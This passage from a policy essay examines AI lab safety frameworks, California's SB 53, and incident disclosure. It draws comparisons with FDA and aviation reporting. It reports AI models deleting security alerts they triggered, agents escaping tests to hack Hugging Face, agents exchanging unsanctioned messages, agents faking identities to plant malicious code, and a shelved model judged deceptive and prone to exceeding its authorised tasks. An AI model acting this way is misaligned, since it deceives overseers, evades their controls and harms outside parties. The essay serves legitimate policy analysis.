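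This promise is much looser than the drug rule. It sets no deadline for the halt, and company leaders make the final decision on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. Read literally, it could let the halt end once OpenAI had written the new standards, although another passage requires working safeguards during development. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The drug rule doesn't let a company continue a dangerous trial on the grounds that a rival is running a worse one.

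A promise to halt also gives a company an incentive to play down evidence of danger. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy. Karnofsky recalled "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a positive finding could have forced a slowdown while competitors carried on. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Drug companies have a similar incentive to play down bad results, but the FDA receives safety data and can act on it.

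### How California makes a framework binding

SB 53 gives these private rules some legal force. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law lists the subjects the framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous abilities and the safeguards that follow, but the developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards. Once the framework is in force, breaking it is a violation, even if the law does not itself require what the developer promised. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the approach as "very light-touch".

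Companies therefore have a reason to promise less in the document that the law enforces. Gallagher writes that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them, and kept its more detailed policy voluntary.

OpenAI also has two documents, the *Preparedness Framework* and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) published the second on 28 May and identifies it as the company's framework under SB 53. Its highest tier for hacking ability repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s definition of Critical almost word for word, but does not include the promise to halt development. The company commits only to not deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Since May, therefore, a failure to follow the halt clause in the *Preparedness Framework* would not necessarily violate SB 53. It could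 still be evidence under other laws, and California's November lawsuit against OpenAI uses the *Preparedness Framework* in this way.

If every internal rule became enforceable, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to delete the ambitious ones. That is a reason to let companies keep a strict internal policy alongside a weaker, enforceable one. But with two documents, customers and officials may not know which promises they can rely on, particularly if the company quotes the stricter one in public but can be held only to the weaker one in court.

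### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of this part of the law came in February 2026, before OpenAI published its second document. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached that threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had met the warning level on all three of the company's main hacking tests.

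OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists strong safeguards against misalignment for models rated High for hacking ability before large-scale internal deployment. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer or works against it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

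OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently through a long series of steps. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, since an earlier and weaker model had already scored highest in the world on tests of independent work. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

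The Midas Project has the better argument on the text. In the framework's main table, the phrase "in conjunction with" appears only in the column for risks, where OpenAI explains how an autonomous model could get past the company's controls. The column for safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI can point to a second table, which lists a misalignment report as a possible response to long-range autonomy in any model rated High. That could mean autonomy was always the intended trigger, but it makes equal sense as a rule for models rated High only in biology. The wording had also puzzled at least one neutral reader. The online summary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* included misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High hacking rating but added "probably".

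The evidence on autonomy was also thin. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes. When testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried GPT-5.3-Codex, it was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. In one simulated network, the model found a key in a log, used it to enter the system that held the security alerts, and deleted the alerts it had set off. The model had been told to attack the network, so this does not prove misalignment, but the safeguards are meant for this kind of ability.

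OpenAI applied different standards of proof to two uncertain abilities. It assumed that the model might be capable of dangerous hacking because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model was not autonomous because it had no good evidence of autonomy. A cautious reading would have treated both abilities the same way. OpenAI monitored internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and conceded that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

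No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the complaint. California's attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and its later lawsuit against OpenAI did not cite SB 53. Gallagher pointed out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships. The law can penalise a developer for breaking its framework, but it gives nobody a quick way to delay a release during a dispute.

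### The training pause of summer 2026

The halt clause itself came into question after the Hugging Face intrusion. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that several safety experts thought OpenAI's models had reached the Critical threshold. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading supported this, but conceded that the first part of the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", which the intrusion might not have shown. The second part, on new kinds of attack, has no such condition, so the dispute there would be over whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target and the agents' strategy was new. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold.

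Johnston also returned to his February complaint. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked on their own for days, so they appeared to meet even OpenAI's narrower test for misalignment safeguards.

On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, a model then in development, might have Critical hacking ability. Eleven days later it announced that it had slowed its work:

| What OpenAI stopped | Position on 18 August |
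|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Stopped immediately after the Hugging Face incident; OpenAI soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each type of work separately |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Paused for two weeks |
| Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | A significant number of tasks still paused |
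| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold, with no date for starting |

OpenAI continued work on Astra that met the new requirements rather than halting all development. It could argue that its evidence was only preliminary, or that the new safeguards were enough for the work to continue. Either argument would be easier to assess if OpenAI had published its standard for Critical models in advance. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but in August 2026 it was still planning to do so.

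The condition for restarting the largest run is also vague. OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" from smaller experiments but did not say publicly what result would be enough. In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the pauses as a substantial step but noted that outsiders could not verify how much the pauses had slowed the company. He quoted Altman's assurance that great new models were still coming soon and that the slowdown affected later releases.

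OpenAI also had commercial reasons to pause. Joshua Saxe, quoted in the newsletter, argued that no company would want to train models that hack their way out of test environments and expose it to lawsuits. In Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), the analyst Harrison Rolfes suggested that talk of caution helped both companies win over investors before selling shares. These motives don't make the pause less useful, but they could fade. A company that stops because a recent incident was embarrassing may be slower to stop when nobody outside has noticed a problem.

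### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. According to the *Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

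This halt was triggered by alignment tests, which measure what a model tends to do, rather than by the capability thresholds in the table. A less capable model that lies to its users might pass every capability test, so a developer needs both kinds of evidence before a release. The decision is also the clearest sign that OpenAI will delay a product over test results alone, before the flaw hurts a customer. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

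Shelving a release keeps a model away from customers, but does not necessarily stop the developer's own staff or software from using it. OpenAI's models caused their worst incidents of 2026 inside the company's research systems. If a model is too deceptive to sell, the developer should also explain what the model is still allowed to do internally, and under what supervision.

### Two proposals for California

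In response to Governor Newsom's executive order N-9-26 of 18 September, Anthropic and OpenAI proposed different ways to stop a dangerous AI system. The Russian technology site iXBT describes both plans in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*.

Anthropic's proposal of 15 October would let the attorney general ask a court to temporarily suspend a model's release, internal use or further development if an independent assessment had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. To make such assessments possible, developers would publish risk reports at least every six months, and assessors would have access to the most powerful models and to internal information. A state-controlled fund would pay the assessors so that they did not depend on the companies they were judging.

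In its letter of 20 October, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises. It objected to the phrase "kill switch" because no single button works for every system. Depending on the danger, an operator might stop a training run, isolate one agent, cut off its tools or network access, or suspend a whole service. The duty would fall on whoever controls the operation, which could be the developer, a cloud provider or a business using the model. A developer can't switch off copies of an open-weight model, which anybody can download, when they run on other people's computers.

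The plans overlap because Anthropic also proposed "circuit breakers" that could cut off an agent, a customer or an entire model. They differ mainly in who can force a halt and on what evidence. Anthropic's court order would require the most: an assessor's finding, a decision by the attorney general and a judge's agreement. It would suit a slow dispute, such as whether a company may keep using a model that assessors think could help attack a power grid. It would not have helped on the weekend when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because no outsider knew what the agents were doing.

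OpenAI's mechanism could work within minutes and on weak evidence, but the account of its letter contains no standard for deciding when a threat exists. The on-call staff on 27 June could have stopped the hacking test but thought stopping it was unnecessary. A duty to use the mechanism would have changed their decision only if it had come with a list of events that require a halt, such as agents in separate runs communicating without permission. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research argued that independent oversight should also examine cases where a developer failed to act.

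In the hotel case, a shutdown duty should require the model to be disconnected from the doors as soon as an alert shows that it has locked a fire exit, even if no one yet knows why. The court order would apply if the developer put the model back in control a week later against the advice of independent assessors.

On 18 November, the state agencies recommended letting the state order emergency shutdowns, so legislators will have to decide what evidence the state needs and whether a judge must agree first. They could follow the FDA, which normally tries to resolve a problem with the sponsor before imposing a clinical hold, but does not have to when patients face an immediate and serious risk. A similar rule for AI would require officials to go to court before stopping a system unless people are in immediate danger.

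## Should companies disclose before they are sure?

Most laws let an AI developer wait until it has a reasonable belief that something serious happened, and they seldom require it to tell the public even then. Some critics think developers owe people more, and should speak up while they are still checking. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The developer alone holds the information.
2. Other people could use it to avoid harm.
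3. An early disclosure that admits its uncertainty costs less than the harm it may prevent.
4. So the developer ought to disclose before it has confirmation.

A developer may be unsure whether an incident happened, or sure that it happened but unsure of its cause or extent. The company behind the hotel front-desk model, for example, may not know whether the model reached a real hotel's server. Or it may know that the model did, but not why, or how many passport scans it copied. OpenAI's disclosure framework mostly covers the second kind of uncertainty. Staff have to establish the basic facts before disclosing, although the Indian Express described the framework as informing the public "even before investigating". The ethical argument is more demanding, because it would sometimes require a company to disclose while it still doubts that anything happened.

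### What outsiders can find out for themselves

Outsiders have discovered some incidents without a developer's help. Hugging Face noticed its intruder before OpenAI did, and four researchers uncovered the German wiki. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of 18 recorded incidents, describes tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran in late July with internet access enabled. Agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Some created fake identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. However, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that cloud providers, partner companies and businesses that build on a model may each see only part of an incident.

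The developer is therefore not always the only one with the information, but the case for early disclosure requires only that it have something other people need and cannot get in time. Outsiders usually see the effect without the cause. In mid-July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in, but not whose agent it was. Only OpenAI could say which models had done it, what task they were working on and whether they were still running.

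When several parties each hold part of the evidence, disclosing early can be the quickest way to become sure. If OpenAI had mentioned its escaped hacking agents when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the two companies might have compared evidence and identified the intruder up to three days sooner than OpenAI did.

Developers have more exclusive control over information about how often such behaviour occurs. Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that their record contains only what companies and testers chose to disclose, so they cannot estimate how common the behaviour is.

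### Who could act on a warning

Sharing a warning between airlines might have saved lives in 1974. On 1 December, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that investigators learned another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

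A pilot who knew about the near miss could have stayed higher, even without proof that another crew would make the same mistake.

Warnings about AI vary more in usefulness than warnings about computer intrusions. A hotel that hears an intruder may have accessed its server can change its passwords that afternoon, but a member of the public who hears that a model may have misbehaved somewhere can do nothing. Other developers can do more. OpenAI, quoted by Financial Express, argued that published examples "may help identify problems other AI developers might encounter" as their systems improve. A rival that had heard in June about agents turning a software repository into a message board could have searched its own logs for the same behavior.

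*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) counts information from developers among the ways to reduce risk, because governments and other organisations can also use it to build defences. This is a good reason to tell people who can act on the information, but a much weaker reason to tell everyone.

### Warnings that would help attackers

A public warning also reaches people who want to exploit the problem. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies had already consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. They did not reveal which algorithms were affected, their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They backed a faster move to post-quantum standards, which use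 different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

A useful disclosure was possible because defenders and attackers needed different facts. A bank needs to know only that it should switch standards sooner, while an attacker needs to know how the attack works. These facts are harder to separate when the fix is a change to widely used software, because attackers can study the fix and work out what was wrong.

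Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected any system in use, so Anthropic could inform cryptographers without putting anyone at risk.

The December approach had drawbacks. Attackers now know that the weaknesses exist and that an AI model can find them. A bank abroad cannot tell which of its systems to replace first. The companies also wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders cannot check this without the dates. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, had called the discoveries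 a "significant threat", while the companies saw no immediate threat. These assessments are consistent if the danger is large but not yet close.

Waiting for certainty would not reduce the risk of helping attackers, because publishing a confirmed weakness is more dangerous than publishing a suspected one. That risk is a reason not to publish details, however good the evidence, but it hardly applies to a confidential report to the government or the system's owner, which is how security researchers already report flaws. Confidential reports can still leak. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gathered the views of 23 experts on reporting attacks against AI agents, and their concerns included data leaks and attacks on the reporting system itself. A single government database of unrepaired weaknesses would be an obvious target. Kolt and colleagues suggested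 that developers could send dangerous findings only to the agencies that need them.

### What a false alarm costs

Whether an early warning is worth its cost depends on who receives it. Suppose the developer can warn the hotel today or wait a week for confirmation. Let *p* be the chance that the break-in is real, *D* the damage that a warning today would prevent and a warning next week would not, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Warning today is better if

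*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

or, rearranged, if *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*D* + *F*).

Suppose a prompt warning of a real break-in would prevent $100,000 of damage, and a false warning would waste $10,000 of the hotel's staff time. The developer should call if it thinks the chance of a real break-in is above about 9 percent, so at 20 percent it shouldn't wait.

Suppose the developer is considering a press release instead. Announcing a possible theft of passport scans could cost the hotel $2 million in lost bookings and would prevent no more damage than a phone call. On these numbers, the developer would need to be about 95 percent sure of the theft before announcing it. Evidence that justifies calling the hotel can therefore be far too weak to justify an announcement.

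An honest hedge lowers *F* only if readers notice it. A security team that reads "we think this may have happened" will check its logs, but a headline writer might leave out the "may", and a later correction rarely reaches everyone who saw the headline. This part of the objection applies almost entirely to public disclosure.

### Too many reports to read

The calculation treats each warning separately, but a person who has received 100 false alarms will give the next warning less attention, so *F* grows with the number of reports. The best evidence of this problem comes from drug trials.

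Between 2006 and 2014, the FDA's cancer and blood-disease office received an average of 17,686 expedited reports of suspected reactions a year, or about 70 every working day. FDA officials audited a random sample of 160 reports from 2015 and published the result as *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016). They found that 22 of the 160, or 14 percent, were informative. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be between 8 and 19 percent.

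Mezher (2016) writes in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* that only 38 of the 160 reports met all three legal criteria for reporting, and that more than half described reactions already listed in the drug's safety information. Of the 38, 16 concerned "anticipated" events, which patients with the disease often suffer whether or not they take the drug. According to *Identifying Anticipated Events of Future Clinical Trials*, the FDA thinks that single reports of such events are generally uninformative.

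The FDA had rewritten the rule in 2010 to cut the number of useless reports, but the number per drug rose slightly. According to the audit, the causes were companies' fear of liability, differences between countries' rules, and unclear thresholds for reporting groups of events. Meredith Chuk, a medical officer in the same office, said in a 2017 talk that these reports had made real safety signals much harder to detect, according to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events*.

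This objection is serious against frequent reporting but weaker against early reporting. Most of the useless reports repeated what the FDA and the trial doctors already knew, or described illnesses that would have happened anyway, rather than raising premature suspicions that later proved false. A company that fears punishment for leaving something out, but not for sending too much, will send everything.

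The remedy is to require companies to report new findings as they arise and to summarise the rest as rates. For example, a developer whose model tries to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of adversarial runs can report that figure, then report again immediately if the rate doubles or an attempt succeeds outside a test. The FDA has moved in the same direction. In December 2025 guidance, summarised in *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, it asked companies for a systematic process to review all their accumulating safety data.

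AI regulators will need to filter reports more than drug regulators do, because software can generate reports as well as alerts. Sidhu and colleagues say that high volumes of alerts already burden the people who review them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes letting agents file incident reports themselves, and includes filters against floods of spurious reports in the basic design. Unlike the worry about attackers, the objection that there would be too many reports applies most strongly to confidential ones, because a regulator has to read what it receives and the public does not.

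### Companies that look less

A developer that never tests whether its model can help make a weapon has no such results to report. Kolt and colleagues warned that a legal duty to disclose the results of safety tests might deter some developers from testing rigorously. Companies may also keep fewer written records. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), lawyers commonly warn companies against documenting dangers in writing. Keeping a company's reports confidential only partly solves this, because officials who receive bad news can harm the company, just as press coverage can.

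The cryptography findings may already have shown how a government's response can discourage early disclosure. Shortly before the companies' statement, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both to suspend their cryptography research, according to an AFP story carried by Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The NSA did not immediately respond to AFP. The companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The NSA may have had good reasons for its request, but a developer that expects to be asked to stop its research after a candid report has a reason to be less candid.

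One answer is to require every developer by law to test for biological abilities before a release, so that a company could no longer avoid bad news by not looking. A company could still test half-heartedly, by giving the model poor tools or too few attempts, so the law would have to specify how hard testers must try or let outsiders repeat the tests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* adds a duty to keep records that outsiders can examine. Sparse records would then look bad in court, which would give the company a reason to write more down instead of less.

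A required test covers only dangers that somebody thought to list. In May 2026, no rule required OpenAI to check whether its agents were leaving messages for one another, and staff noticed by chance or out of curiosity. To learn of dangers like this, regulators depend on people who come across something odd and are willing to say so. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, emphasised whistleblowers' role in bringing systemic risks to light. It left open whether to protect contractors, weighing stronger accountability against the cost of extra reporting channels. SB 53 left contractors out, which looks like the wrong choice for finding dangers that required tests miss.

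Outside testers need protection as well, since a developer could sue them or close their accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a safe harbour, which would protect testers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they disclose responsibly and do not take or misuse sensitive data. Developers could grant most of this protection by contract without waiting for a law.

These measures make it harder for a company to avoid finding problems, but they do not make it more willing to report them, because it will still weigh how a report could hurt it in court.

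### Reports that end up in court

An early report is evidence that the company suspected a problem on that date. California's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on what the company told the attorney general's office about its losses of control. Hedging offers limited protection, because a company that writes "our model may have entered your server" gives good evidence that it had reason to investigate that day. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the result in cyber insurance, where companies bury their investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and others learn nothing from them.

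This objection also applies to confidential reports unless a law protects them. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, so journalists cannot obtain them, but the attorney general can still obtain them and sue.

Aviation regulators faced the same difficulty after the TWA crash. In May 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, set up its own reporting programme. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. It therefore asked NASA to act as a neutral third party. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA funds and NASA runs, opened in April 1976.

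NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends it in. Nobody has to.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience screen it within five working days. If it describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever can fix it.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA combines reports about the same event.
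4. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, as proof of filing, and destroys the original.
5. Selected reports go into a public database with all identifying details removed.

In return, the FAA waives fines and suspensions for the violation, though it may still record that one occurred. The violation must have been unintentional, and the reporter must have had no others in the previous five years. The event must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The reporter must also file within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it. This is another constructive knowledge standard, so a pilot does not get more time by missing a violation they should have noticed.

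The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, and NASA had issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Many of the resulting changes are mundane. After one alert in 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots could miss in bad weather.

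| | Expedited drug-trial reports | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies, because the law requires it | Mostly individuals, by choice |
| Volume | 17,686 a year at one FDA office, 2006–2014 | More than 10,000 a month |
| Who reads them | The FDA and the doctors running the trials | Analysts employed to do so |
| Reporter's incentive | Avoid blame for leaving something out | Avoid a penalty for an honest mistake |
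| Yield | 14 percent informative in a 2015 sample | About 1 alert per 280 reports |

The yields measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable. But the aviation system has kept working for 50 years even though hardly any of its reports lead to an alert. It employs people to read them, and reports that produce no alert can still help researchers study fatigue or misread charts. A low yield does much more damage when the readers are doctors who also have patients to treat.

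The AI industry could easily copy some of this. An engineer or contractor who saw agents leaving one another messages could write to a neutral body, which would notice if staff at three companies described the same thing. Protecting companies is harder. Only a few firms train frontier models, so a report of 1,200 agents sharing a message board would identify OpenAI to anyone who follows the subject. Kolt and colleagues concede that anonymity may fail in such cases. The aviation waiver also excludes accidents and does not stop an injured passenger from suing. A similar waiver for AI might have covered the message board in May but not the attack on Hugging Face in July.

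Reporting under such a system can be mandatory. Pustozerova and colleagues point to the EU's Regulation 376/2014, which legally requires aviation staff to report certain events and generally protects them from punishment for honest mistakes.

### Proposals for tiered and confidential reporting

Many current proposals build on ideas from Kolt and colleagues in 2024. Under their plan, only governments would receive details of training methods and planned training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive reports of incidents and risks, possibly with the company's name removed. A developer would receive information only if it contributed some, and might also pay a deposit, refunded gradually if it took part in good faith.

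Sharing safety information only with contributors gives companies a reason to join, but it would keep that information from the developers that most need it. If one company found that its agents could defeat a widely used sandbox, withholding the warning from a rival outside the scheme would do nothing to protect the rival's customers. Urgent warnings should go to every developer that uses the sandbox.

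Later work has focused on incentives and deadlines. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests giving firms that disclose near misses liability protection or good-faith credit with regulators. It also proposes deadlines for mandatory reports, from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* favours voluntary, anonymised reports to a government database, which would give the industry trend analysis and advice on good practice in return. It opposes blanket immunity for companies that obtain a safety certificate.

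Lawmakers could protect a company's early warning without protecting the conduct it reports. A law could bar plaintiffs from using the warning as evidence while still letting them obtain the logs and sue over the damage. If a developer's model had copied hotel guests' passports, the developer could then phone the hotel on the first day without giving plaintiffs an admission to use in court, and the guests would keep their claims. A safe harbour that also covered the copying would leave the guests to bear the losses.

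Outside assessors could take on some of the disclosure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers how much to publish when independent experts work inside a developer. Complete secrecy makes developers more willing to let assessors in, but puts them under no public pressure to fix anything. Announcing only that a review took place is a small improvement, since readers still don't learn what it found. A standard rating would help readers compare companies if the reviews were similar in scope. Assessors could also publish a full report after giving the developer a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, while keeping control of the text. A full report is the best option for holding companies to account but too slow for a warning, so assessors would also need permission to alert a victim or regulator directly.

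The content of reports also needs to improve. Pustozerova and colleagues propose that reports describe an agent's memory, tools and degree of autonomy, and the steps that led to the incident. EU rules for high-risk systems require companies to keep logs for at least six months, which the same researchers say may be too short to catch an attack that builds slowly. Six months would also have been too short in the case of OpenAI's file about lakes, which apparently went unnoticed for longer.

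Reports tied to new products would miss many of these cases. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) compares two ways to report on models that only the developer's staff use. Adding a section to a released model's safety report is convenient, but it can omit internal work that did not contribute to that release, such as evaluations. A separate, regular report would include such work, though it would be a new practice for developers. The test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion was internal work of this kind.
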